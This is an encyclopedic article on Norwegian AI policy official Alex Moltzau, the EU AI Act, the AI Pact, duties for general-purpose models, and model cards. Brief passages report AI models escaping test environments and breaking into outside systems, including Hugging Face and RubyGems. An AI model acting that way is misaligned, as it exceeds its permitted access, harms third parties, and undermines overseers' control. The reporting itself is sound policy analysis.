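# Alex Moltzau on European AI policy and the AI Act

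## Moltzau's career and his 500 days of writing about AI

Alex Moltzau is a Norwegian artificial intelligence (AI) policy official who is helping to set up KI Norge, the Norwegian government's AI unit, within the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency. He focuses there on national computing capacity, the supply of machines powerful enough to train and run AI models. Before that he worked in Brussels at the European AI Office, the European Commission body that helps implement the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which sets duties for AI according to risk. He also wrote an article about AI every day for 500 days.

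Some descriptions of Moltzau are out of date and still place him in Brussels. The Org's *Alex Moltzau*, a page on a site that collects organisation charts, lists him as a current policy officer at the AI Office. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Alex Moltzau*, a profile at the University of Cambridge centre where he is a policy fellow, gives his KI Norge post and puts the Brussels job in the past tense. Another of the centre's pages, about his fellowship, gives the new post in its heading, but the text below still describes him as leading work at the AI Office.

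Most of what follows about his career comes from such profiles, which people usually write themselves. This matters little for employers and degrees, but statements about what he "helped" to bring about are best read as his own account.

### From sustainability start-ups to a daily article

Moltzau came to AI from entrepreneurship. Taplio, an analytics service for LinkedIn users, reproduces his description of his early working life: marketing director, two years running a design agency, a co-working space, and then Young Sustainable Impact (YSI), an organisation for young people who wanted to start environmentally useful companies. He lists starting YSI among his achievements and puts its network at 10,000 "earthpreneurs". Outside reporting supports at least the network's size. *Students for sustainability*, an Eco-Business profile of the two students who founded YSI's Southeast Asian branch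 in 2017, traces the idea to Oslo and gives a figure of 10,053 young entrepreneurs from 170 countries.

He then studied social anthropology with computer science and joined KPMG Norway, the accounting and consulting firm, as an associate in risk consulting. By his account, he worked there on AI applications and international development, mainly for the United Nations and the Red Cross.

The writing project, which he tagged #500daysofAI, ran in 2019 and 2020. Its rule was to publish one new article about artificial intelligence every day for 500 days. He published on Medium, an open blogging platform, and covered topics ranging from machine-learning methods to climate and national AI strategies. He describes it as a personal project, separate from his job, and in the same text calls himself an avid writer on climate change and technology.

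A writer who spends a day on each article can report what is in a new policy document while people are still discussing it, and over sixteen months can cover far more subjects than a specialist would. That schedule leaves little time for interviews, original data, or reconsidering an argument after someone has objected to it. The five hundred articles are therefore good evidence of breadth and persistence, but weaker evidence of expertise in any one subject.

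In October 2023, when the Norwegian government was about to appoint a minister for digitalisation and AI, Moltzau searched its 2024 budget proposals for references to AI. He found 85, spread over every ministry except Children and Families; Trade, Industry and Fisheries; and Petroleum and Energy. Datacenter Forum's *Norway Set to Announce New Minister for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence* repeated the count from Medium. Such a count can be done quickly and without a research grant, yet it was useful enough for a trade publication to include in a news story. A mention can refer to a large programme or be a passing phrase, so the count measures how widely the word had spread through government, not how much money followed it. It also doesn't show whether the ministries responsible for fisheries and petroleum had no AI projects or just left them out of the text.

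### Two degrees and a research consortium

Moltzau holds a master's degree in Social Data Science from the University of Copenhagen and a European master's degree in Artificial Intelligence for Public Services, which four technical universities, including the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, run jointly. The OECD's contributor profile, *Alex Moltzau*, lists his thesis subjects as sustainable AI and the use of model cards (short standard descriptions of an AI model) in the public sector.

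Moltzau moved into policy after his studies, at NORA, the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Research Consortium, a publicly owned group of 11 universities and university colleges and five research institutes. He coordinated its work on policy and ethics, mapped AI projects across Norwegian research and government, and sat on the committee that managed Norway's AI agreement with the United States Department of Energy. His profiles also credit him with a part in larger decisions, including the "AI billion", a large public investment in AI research. His work there brought him into regular contact with ministries, one of which later sent him to Brussels.

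### What the AI Act requires

The job Moltzau moved to is hard to understand without knowing the AI Act, which he presented in early 2025 to Skate, a council of senior managers from Norwegian public agencies. His slides, the European AI Office's *EU AI Act*, set out the law's structure clearly, though they are an official summary and not a statement of his own opinions.

The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It prohibits a few practices outright, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse as a result. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device, remain legal, but the provider must manage the risks, control the quality of the data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate and secure. Providers of chatbots that users could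 mistake for a person have a lighter duty to make sure users are told they are talking to a machine. The Act adds no rules for the lowest-risk group, which includes spam filters and AI in video games.

Sorting by use does not work well for a general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Other companies build such a model into many products, so the same model may end up in a spam filter and in a hiring tool. The Act therefore sets separate duties for the developers of these models. Developers of the most capable ones must also address systemic risk, the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm.

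Supervision follows the same split. National authorities mostly oversee AI systems, while the AI Office in Brussels oversees general-purpose models. Three bodies give advice: the AI Board, through which member states coordinate, a scientific panel of independent experts, and an advisory forum that collects the views of companies and other interested groups. The European Commission says the Board's main task is to make sure countries apply the Act effectively, with support from the AI Office.

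The AI Office has considerable powers. According to EUbusiness, it can test general-purpose models, request information from developers and impose sanctions, and it had more than 140 staff at launch, including lawyers, economists and technology specialists. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking skills, the models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* recounts that OpenAI reported this to the AI Office as well as to the public. The disclosure does not prove that the Act compelled it, but Europe now had a regulator responsible for such models to receive the report, which it had lacked three years earlier.

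The timetable on Moltzau's slides is partly out of date. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was to take effect in steps until August 2027. Technical standards were supposed to help companies meet the high-risk requirements and, according to the slides, were due in August 2025. The standards were late, and in 2026 the EU amended the Act to give companies more time.

| Rules | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
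|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Apply |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Apply |
| Transparency, e.g. for chatbots | 2 August 2026 | Apply |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The most demanding rules for AI systems do not yet apply. But the duties for general-purpose models have applied for more than a year, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach them.

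### A Norwegian in the AI Office

According to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Policy Fellowship for Alex Moltzau*, he joined the AI Office "the day it went live". This most likely refers to mid-June 2024, when the Office's units started work, rather than early 2024, when the Commission formally created it. The Norwegian digitalisation ministry sent him as a seconded national expert, an official whom a national administration lends to the Commission for a limited period. He worked in unit A2, Artificial Intelligence Regulation and Compliance.

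A Norwegian civil servant can help carry out an EU law, even though Norway is not an EU member, because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), an agreement that extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. When the EU passes a law that matters for that market, a joint committee of the EU and the three countries can add it to the agreement, and Norway then writes it into national law. Norwegian companies can sell across Europe on equal terms, and in exchange Norway adopts many EU rules without a vote in the EU Council or a seat in the European Parliament.

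The AI Act is one of these rules. In *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*, a Norwegian Government speech to a business audience, the speaker promised that Norway was adopting the Act "on Europe's timeline" so that its companies would not be disadvantaged. A country in that position has good reason to place people where officials work out the details. Much of the Act's practical meaning depends on guidelines, standards and implementing acts (Commission legal acts that set uniform detailed rules), and the Commission's staff prepare many of these after the politicians have voted.

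Secondment is also close to the only way for most Norwegians to join the AI Office, because the European Commission has required applicants for contract posts there to be citizens of an EU member state. Seconded experts come under other arrangements. The European Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2024), for a place in the same unit A2, uses a form that mentions an "in-kind agreement" with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, under which these countries can contribute staff instead of money. The first term for that post was one year.

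The Commission requires seconded experts to act only in its interest while they work there, so Moltzau did not represent Norway. The home country mostly gains knowledge and contacts. One small example is the Skate presentation, where he told the heads of Norwegian agencies what was coming and when.

Moltzau says his work ranged from recruitment and events to legal drafting. He put together the AI Pact, a Commission initiative in which organisations voluntarily prepare for the Act before its duties apply. He also co-wrote the draft implementing act on AI regulatory sandboxes, in which providers develop or test AI systems for a limited time under a regulator's supervision.

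In March 2025, while still in the post, he spent three days in Cambridge as a policy fellow. Fellows bring questions, and the centre finds academics to discuss them with. His included the EU lawyer Catherine Barnard and Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research. One of his six questions was whether general-purpose models would dominate the scientific panel's attention in the coming years at the expense of narrower, high-risk systems that matter to member states. Another was how the AI Office was dealing with the environmental effects of AI in its detailed rules. His questions show which parts of the Act he considered unsettled nine months into the job, though not his positions on them.

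### The return to Norway

His profile gives no date for the move home. KI Norge was still taking shape in mid-2026. Kragh (2026), in *DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use*, interviewed its incoming director, Hans Christian Holte, that June and described a body meant to speed up the use of AI in both companies and the public sector. The Norwegian Digitalisation Agency's *KI Norge* describes the unit's web portal, which has a narrower purpose of collecting guidance and documented cases for public employees and managers. In its speech on industrial AI, the government said the biggest barrier to adoption was a lack of competence, not technology or regulation, and gave KI Norge the task of lowering it. The government also mentioned Olivia, a supercomputer with 17 times the country's previous capacity, and Moltzau's work on computing concerns this sort of resource.

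Moltzau had asked for a unit like this before it existed. Probably around the end of 2023, he wrote *Innspill fra Alex Moltzau til Digitaliseringsstrategien*, a submission to the government's digitalisation strategy, as a private citizen. His only recommendation was to immediately set up a national coordinating unit for AI in the public sector. He wanted the unit to support projects and help agencies learn from one another, but not to issue fines, because he thought one body could not both do that and act as a facilitator. He pointed to Britain's Office for Artificial Intelligence and to AI.gov in the United States as models. He also admitted that an overview of public-sector AI projects, which he had built with the Digitalisation Agency, was quickly losing quality because too little work was going into keeping it current.

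The government's eventual design resembles his proposal. KI Norge gives guidance, while a different agency, the Norwegian Communications Authority, has the job of coordinating supervision. The resemblance does not show that he influenced the decision, and separating a coordinating unit from the regulator is not an unusual idea. The submission has the same strengths and weaknesses as his daily articles. It is short and concrete, and it draws on something he had built himself, but it gives only one sentence to fines, the point a sceptic would challenge. Moltzau does not address the objections that a regulator that also advises learns earlier where companies struggle, and that a company may take advice more seriously when it comes from the body that can punish it.

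## His work on AI ethics, climate and Nordic AI policy

### Climate and the footprint of computing

Moltzau was interested in climate before he worked on AI policy, and his first master's thesis, which mapped sustainable AI, combined the two. His OECD profile also lists him in the Expert Group on Compute & Climate at the OECD, which advises its mostly wealthy member countries on policy.

"Sustainable AI" can mean using AI to cut emissions, for example by forecasting wind power more accurately so that a grid operator can keep fewer gas plants running in reserve. It can also mean cutting the emissions from AI's own electricity use and hardware. Work that does well on both counts may still harm the climate. MIT's *Climate change and machine learning* reports a 2024 talk in which the MIT professor Priya Donti warned about machine learning's energy demand and its role in business models that are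 bad for the climate. An efficient model that runs on clean power can help an oil company find more oil, which matters in a petroleum exporter like Norway.

Moltzau has addressed both the use of AI for sustainability and AI's own environmental footprint. The LinkedIn text that Taplio reproduces describes his focus as developing and applying AI for "increased global sustainability", which mostly concerns the first. His policy work deals more often with the second. In Cambridge he asked how the AI Office was handling AI's environmental effects, and a Nordic expert group he belonged to called for a standard way to assess them. It is unclear from the thesis topic alone which meaning he had in mind.

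Vijay Gadepally of MIT Lincoln Laboratory separates a data centre's "operational carbon", the emissions from running its processors, from its "embodied carbon", the emissions from constructing the building. Discussions of AI's footprint often leave out construction, according to an MIT article on generative AI. In Norway, where nearly all electricity comes from hydropower and wind, counting only operational carbon would make a data centre look almost clean, however high the emissions from building it. It would also leave out the fossil power that the same electricity could have replaced elsewhere. These measurement problems bear directly on Moltzau's present job, since the Centre for Science and Policy lists him as co-rapporteur on AI compute at the Digitalisation Agency.

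### Model cards in public services

Moltzau's second thesis was about how the public sector could use model cards, which state a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. The format comes from a 2019 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, and Habitat Thinking's *Mitchell-Extended Model Cards* lists its nine sections. The table below fills them in for an invented model that helps a benefits agency decide which housing-benefit claims to check for errors.

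| Section | Entry for the invented benefits model |
|---|---|
| Model details | Scores each claim for the risk of an error; second version, built in-house |
| Intended use | Choosing claims for a caseworker to check; never for refusing or stopping a payment |
| Factors | Country of birth, age, type of household |
| Metrics | Share of wrong claims the model catches; share of correct claims it flags |
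| Evaluation data | 10,000 random claims, which staff checked by hand |
| Training data | Five years of claims that caseworkers had chosen to check |
| Quantitative analyses | Catches 80% of wrong claims; flags 4.2% of correct claims overall, 2.5% for people born in Norway and 11% for people born abroad |
| Ethical considerations | People whose claims the model flags may wait longer for money |
| Caveats and recommendations | Test again whenever the benefit rules change |

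The card's quantitative analyses are its most useful part. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 claims contain an error and the model flags 400 of them. It also flags 400 of the 9,500 correct claims, which gives the overall figure of 4.2%. Of those correct claims, 7,600 came from people born in Norway, and the model flagged 190 of them, or 2.5%. The other 1,900 came from people born abroad, and it flagged 210, or 11%. People born abroad who file correct claims are therefore more than four times as likely to face a check, a difference that a manager would miss by looking only at the overall figure.

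The card also suggests that past checks may be the cause. Caseworkers chose which claims to check, so if they looked harder at people born abroad, they would have found more errors in that group, and the model would have learned that pattern. Whether 11% is acceptable is a legal and political question that the card cannot settle, and an agency could publish the card without changing anything.

People who favour model cards disagree about who should read them. xD's *Model card generator*, a US government tool, produces one card for both technical and non-technical readers and prompts developers to test performance across sensitive groups. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Huang, Brooks and Mace, 2024) proposes a separate plain-language card for policymakers. Government bodies would adapt it to their needs, and companies would adopt it voluntarily. A separate card is easier to read, but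 someone has to keep the two documents consistent. Voluntary adoption is a bigger weakness, because a company with a poor result has the least reason to take part. A public agency that buys a system can avoid that problem by requiring the card in the contract.

Even a complete card covers only part of what an auditor needs. Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, examines public systems using its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, which covers whether an agency has adequately documented all aspects of a system's development, implementation and use. The card above describes the model well but does not record how long a check takes, whether caseworkers ever overrule the model, or how a claimant can complain.

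Moltzau's OECD profile gives the subject of the thesis but not its findings, so it does not show how useful he thinks the cards are in government.

### AI ethics and AI safety

Model cards are usually associated with AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination by systems already in use. AI safety is more concerned with failures and misuse of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. Moltzau's profiles describe his work as policy and ethics and do not list AI safety as a subject. He comes closest to it in his Cambridge question about general-purpose models drawing the scientific panel's attention away from high-risk systems. That question does not imply that he thinks the concerns about advanced models are exaggerated.

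*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines how far research on AI ethics and AI safety differs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, mostly from the websites of research organisations and individual researchers. One of them read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to up to three categories of risk. Ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination and exclusion, and safety papers with badly specified systems and a lack of monitoring. Unequal climate and environmental impacts and the lack of any way to contest an automated decision appeared almost entirely in ethics papers, while AI systems that improve themselves appeared almost entirely in safety papers. Moltzau's documented interests are on the ethics side of this division.

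AI ethics and AI safety also share problems, including models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, but they approach them differently. On data transparency, for example, ethics researchers want to know where training data came from so that someone can be held responsible, while safety researchers want to know what a model may have memorised or learned to do.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether the fields are converging. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and compared the lists year by year. The similarity has risen, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike, which would account for some of the rise. Some of the difference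 between the fields may come from where the papers were collected, since the ethics papers come only from two conferences and the safety collection leaves out blog posts, where much of that field's discussion happens.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers still mostly work separately, even when they study similar topics. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of the links in the network stayed within one field. The two fields could still be converging in what they study, since two groups can write about the same problem without working together.

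Publication figures partly address Moltzau's question about attention. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, so safety did not grow by displacing ethics. But some subjects within ethics gained little from the expansion. The four machine-learning conferences that publish most safety research carried only 30 papers focused on race among 3,307 on safety or ethics. These figures are only loosely relevant to the scientific panel, because a conference can accept more papers every year, while a panel of part-time experts has limited hours. Displacement is therefore a more realistic worry for the panel.

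The model card is one place where the two fields already meet. The 2019 template has a section for ethical considerations but none for safety tests. Google's *Explore a model card* now lists both safety evaluations and performance among the usual contents. A government could therefore get information on both kinds of risk by asking for a single document.

### A joint strategy for the Nordic countries

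All five Nordic countries published national AI strategies between 2017 and 2021. *National AI strategies 2017-2023*, a summary by the Nordic research funding body NordForsk, shows that the strategies differ more in emphasis than in direction. Finland stressed business competitiveness, Sweden stressed education and research, and Denmark stressed leadership in ethical AI and more investment in healthcare and transport. Norway's 2020 strategy combined economic growth with privacy and transparency, and named health, energy and public administration as areas for AI.

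According to his OECD profile, Moltzau thinks AI policy has moved from a general approach towards specialised frameworks for particular fields, especially healthcare. NordForsk likewise notes that some countries have followed their first AI strategies with more sector-specific ones. Specialised frameworks suit the way AI is used, since a hospital and a tax office face different risks. But they also make it easier for agencies to duplicate each other's work, which helps explain why he asked the government for a national coordinating unit.

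The EU has made these strategies more alike. Polcumpally (2023), in *Discursive framing and organizational venues*, summarises a study by Frans af Malmborg and Jarle Trondal, who analysed Nordic policy documents and interviewed policymakers. They found that the documents began to refer to EU frameworks in 2018 and concluded that EU ideas shaped national policy. References are weak evidence of influence, because a government may cite the EU to support something it already wanted to do. Finland published its first strategy in 2017, a year before the EU's coordinated plan, and Polcumpally notes that private companies did much to shape Finnish policy.

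Moltzau took part in an attempt to go further. He represented NORA in the Nordic Ethical AI Expert Group, which Nordic Innovation, an organisation under the Nordic Council of Ministers, set up in September 2023. Nordic Innovation's *Nordic AI experts launch five recommendations for ethical AI* lists him among its 23 members. The group recommended:

- a joint Nordic strategy for ethical and responsible AI
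- a Nordic centre for ethical and responsible AI, with a focus on innovation
- coordinated work on large language models for Nordic languages
- a skilled workforce and a competent society
- more transparency about the sustainability of AI technology

The Nordic Labour Journal's *Develop a Nordic AI strategy or get overtaken by multinationals* describes the last of these more concretely, as a standardised method for assessing AI's environmental impact. It also quotes Nordic Innovation's managing director, Svein Berg, as saying that the members agreed on all five. Moltzau can therefore be counted as a supporter of the recommendations, though nothing identifies him as the source of any of them. About two thirds of the members worked for companies, including IKEA, H&M and Accenture, and the five headings include no new restrictions on business.

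Nordic Innovation's *Nordic Ethical AI Expert Group* mainly argues that separate national strategies waste regional strengths and that a joint one would make it easier to align with EU rules. The second point is weaker, because the EU already supplies most of the common rules through the AI Act and, for Norway and Iceland, the EEA agreement. The OECD's *Declaration on AI in the Nordic-baltic Region* records earlier Nordic commitments to work together on skills, access to data and ethical guidelines, yet the expert group still found that a unified approach was lacking. Another strategy could easily fail to produce one too, unless it came with money and someone responsible for it.

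The case for cooperation is stronger for language models. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are so similar that text in one helps a model learn the others, and none of them has much text compared with English. Finland would gain less from pooling text, because Finnish belongs to a different language family, but it could still share computers and engineers.

### The AI billion and the health plan

The Centre for Science and Policy's profile of Moltzau says his policy work across government and the AI community helped to initiate the "AI billion", which it calls the largest funding scheme for AI research in Norway's history. It also says he helped start work on health policy that led to the national plan for AI in health care.

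The Norwegian government set aside at least NOK 1 billion in the summer of 2023. In February 2024, the Research Council of Norway's board decided to spend NOK 850 million of it on four to six AI research centres, according to the council's *Skal opprette forskningssentre for kunstig intelligens* (2024). The council's *The Norwegian government's billion-kroner investment* reports that it received 50 applications and chose six centres, each with up to NOK 200 million over five years. The possible total of NOK 1.2 billion is well above the NOK 850 million originally budgeted. The Norwegian government's *Tale på NORA årskonferanse for 2026* (2026), a speech at NORA's annual conference, puts the allocation at NOK 1.3 billion. One of the centres, led by the research institute Simula, studies the energy use and environmental impact of AI, the subject Moltzau had pursued at the OECD.

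His part in the decision is harder to establish. A presentation by the Research Council of Norway (2023) lists the 13 members of the expert committee that advised on how to use the money, and he is not one of them. This does not contradict his claim, because the committee gave its advice in the autumn, after the government had promised the billion. He may well have argued for the money beforehand, since NORA's member institutions had good reason to want it and policy was his job there. But many others wanted it too, and the official accounts do not record who persuaded the government.

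The health plan is better documented. The health ministry asked the Norwegian Directorate of Health to produce it together with other health agencies, the regional health authorities and KS, the association of local authorities. The deadline was 1 July 2024, and the directorate launched the plan on 13 August, as Tidende's *Ny plan for trygg og effektiv bruk av KI* (2024) reported. It covers 2024 and 2025 and is meant to help hospitals and municipalities adopt AI safely and free up time for health workers. The ministry's assignment included guidance on validating AI tools, an assessment of the risks of large language models, and access to models adapted to Norwegian conditions.

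The Norwegian Directorate of Health traces the plan's recommendations to a national coordination project that delivered its final report in October 2023. Most of the project's steering committee continued as an AI council, which backed the plan. The directorate especially thanks KIN, a network for AI in the health service, and does not mention Moltzau or NORA. Official plans seldom credit individuals, and the only claim in the profile is that he helped start earlier work. If he did, he most likely contributed during the coordination project or before it, while he was at NORA.

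## The AI Act, voluntary commitments and general-purpose AI

### Presenting the Act for the Commission

The European Commission justifies the AI Act mainly by the risks of decisions that nobody can explain. According to its web page *AI Act*, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision. This makes it hard to tell whether the system unfairly disadvantaged a job applicant or someone claiming a public benefit. The Commission thinks older laws give some protection but not enough.

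The slides Moltzau showed to Norwegian agency heads in early 2025 put more weight on innovation. They describe the Act as "future-proof" because standards, codes of practice and later Commission acts can supply the details without a new vote on the law. One slide of the European AI Office deck lists public help for companies, including test facilities, computing power, shared data and advice for small firms. The slides imply that strict rules need not hold a company back if the public sector pays for part of what it needs to comply. But companies cannot prepare properly until the details of the rules arrive, which became a problem for the high-risk rules when their standards were late.

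The slides present Spain as a model of cooperation between countries. It talked to the Commission early and often, asked for clarification on difficult points, and shared its progress with other member states through a subgroup of the AI Board.

These are the Commission's positions. *AI related EU Policy Initiatives* (2026), a slide deck by other presenters, describes the Act's governance in almost the same words. The praise for Spain is more likely to reflect Moltzau's own judgement, because he coordinated the subgroup.

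### Who joins the AI Pact

Moltzau's most visible project in Brussels was the AI Pact. Any company, charity, university or public body can join its network, attend webinars and exchange experience. Companies that provide or use AI systems can also sign pledges. According to the European Commission, each signatory commits to at least three actions: adopting a strategy for governing AI, identifying systems that the Act is likely to class as high-risk, and teaching staff about AI. More than half have made further promises, for example on human oversight or labelling deepfakes.

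According to Moltzau's Cambridge profile, the AI Pact had more than 3,200 members and more than 230 pledgers when he left the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) gives nearly the same figures, with 3,265 members. Only about 7% of members had therefore made a pledge. The membership figure mostly measures interest in information about the Act.

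Most pledgers (63%) are based in the EU, and 23% are based in the United States. They include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, and the Norwegian companies Equinor, Telenor, DNV and Gjensidige. Apple, Meta and the French developer Mistral are missing from the Commission's list. So is Anthropic, although the Centre for Science and Policy profile names it among the companies that took part in the launch. The list may be incomplete, as the Commission acknowledges, or Anthropic may have joined the network without signing the pledges.

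The profile also says that Moltzau "put together" the Pact while working directly with the Commissioner's team. His fellowship page describes his role more narrowly, saying that he worked on the Pact and helped gather the signatories. The Commission says the AI Office drafted the pledges and revised them after companies commented. These accounts are consistent with Moltzau being a coordinator who did much of the practical work, but they do not show who designed the scheme.

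### Pledges and legal duties

A pledge has no legal force. If a bank promises to list its high-risk systems, finds that its credit-scoring software is probably one of them, and then abandons the exercise, no authority can fine it for breaking its word. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the bank will have to follow the software's instructions for use and arrange human oversight, and the software's provider will have to meet the Act's technical requirements. A regulator will be able to punish either one for a breach, even if it signed the Pact.

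Companies still have good reason to prepare voluntarily. A large company may not know which AI tools its departments have bought, and it can take months to find out. An inventory of those tools stays useful even if the deadline moves. The Commission also learns where companies are confused while it can still improve its guidance. Pledgers reported that they needed standards sooner and struggled to see how the Act fits with other laws.

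The objection is that a company can get good publicity from signing and then do very little. The published evidence does not settle whether this happened. By December 2025 the AI Office had received 105 progress reports, fewer than half the number of pledgers. This does not necessarily mean companies broke their promises, because each had 12 months to report and, according to EUbusiness' *100+ companies sign up to EU’s AI Pact pledges* (2024), only a little over a hundred had signed at the start.

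A bigger problem is that the companies reported on themselves. The Commission states that all signatories have "initiated internal processes" to meet the three core commitments, but it then had reports from fewer than half of them. Starting a process also requires little, since a company could do so by setting up a committee, without having identified any high-risk systems.

Developers of the most capable models have had a legal duty to report serious incidents since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for the first year. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI failed to submit the report the Act required, as the Commission has admitted. OpenAI had also signed the Pact, though the Pact's core pledges do not cover incidents.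 A non-binding pledge is unlikely to constrain a company much if the company can miss a binding duty when it faces no fines.

The Pact was meant to get companies ready for the law early, but it also gave them a way to influence it. Pledgers told the AI Office what compliance would cost, and the Commission says their feedback contributed to the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that later postponed the high-risk rules. This does not show that pledgers asked for the delay.

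### The rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute warned about this gap in August 2021, and member states were already discussing it that November. Uuk (2026), who leads European policy at the institute, uses this history in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* to dispute what critics of the EU often say, that ChatGPT took its lawmakers by surprise in late 2022. Uuk has an interest in this account because the institute campaigned for the rules, but the dates support the main point. ChatGPT made the problem urgent, and negotiators agreed on separate duties for general-purpose models in December 2023.

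| Duty | Most models | Open-source models without systemic risk | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model and try to make it misbehave | No | No | Yes |
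| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the total is about 3.6 × 10²⁵, so the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks.

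Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a less reliable guide to danger. A small model trained on a larger model's outputs can become very capable with little computation. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and lets the developer of a model above the threshold argue that it poses none.

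Developers can show they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, which nearly a thousand participants helped to draft and the AI Office published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, like the Pact, but the duties are mandatory. Meta refused to sign, so it must prove compliance another way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must do the same for transparency and copyright. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

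The documentation duty is relevant to Moltzau's Cambridge question about how the Act's detailed rules treat the environment. Developers must document their model's known or estimated energy consumption. Article 53 allows the Commission to set a common way to measure this through a delegated act, which supplements or amends the less essential parts of a law. Without a common method, one developer could count failed training runs while another left them out, and their figures would not be comparable.

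Even with such a method, the information would be limited. Developers give the documentation to the AI Office on request and need not publish it. Most open-source models are exempt, and energy figures leave out embodied carbon.

### From an expert's warning to Commission action

Moltzau also asked how scientists and policymakers would discuss the scientific panel's "qualified alerts" in the years to come. An alert is a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel has 60 members, whom the Act bars from ties to AI developers. The procedure runs as follows:

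1. The panel sends the AI Office a reasoned alert with the relevant facts and a contact at the developer.
2. The Commission informs the AI Board and decides whether to examine the matter.
3. The AI Office can ask the developer for documents and information, and may talk to it informally first.
4. If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
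5. If the tests raise a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model, withdraw it or order a recall.

A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can open an inquiry without one. The panel's influence therefore depends largely on how persuasive its evidence is and whether ignoring it would embarrass the Commission.

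### Whether general-purpose models crowd out other risks

Enforcement has most directly tested Moltzau's Cambridge question about whether general-purpose models would dominate the scientific panel's attention. The law largely directs the panel towards these models. Uuk describes its job as advising on how to classify and evaluate them and warning of systemic risks. Its experts help with other systems only when national authorities ask, and those authorities may have to pay a fee.

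The AI Office has also prioritised general-purpose models since its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August. They went to more than 30 developers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The Office asked how developers secure their models, allow outside testing and monitor use after release. It separately pursued developers that had not published summaries of their training data.

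In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that the Office had sent requests for information on these safety issues, which involved OpenAI and Anthropic models breaking into outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

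Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in such cases. The Commission told Soares that the duties cover a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement." Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that the Act is a product law built around placing things on the market, and a model still in testing may not be on the market. The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose better, because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. But the powers to restrict or recall a product are designed for products that customers can get, so they may be of little use against an unreleased model.

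The unit that enforces the rules for general-purpose models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. But the whole AI Office employs more than 125 people in six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. At the end of July, McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

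That is still a small staff for the job. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) attributes the Office's recruiting difficulties to low pay, slow procedures and the citizenship requirement. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no comparable law to enforce, had about 250 staff. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, filling an important vacancy. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the enforcement team to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

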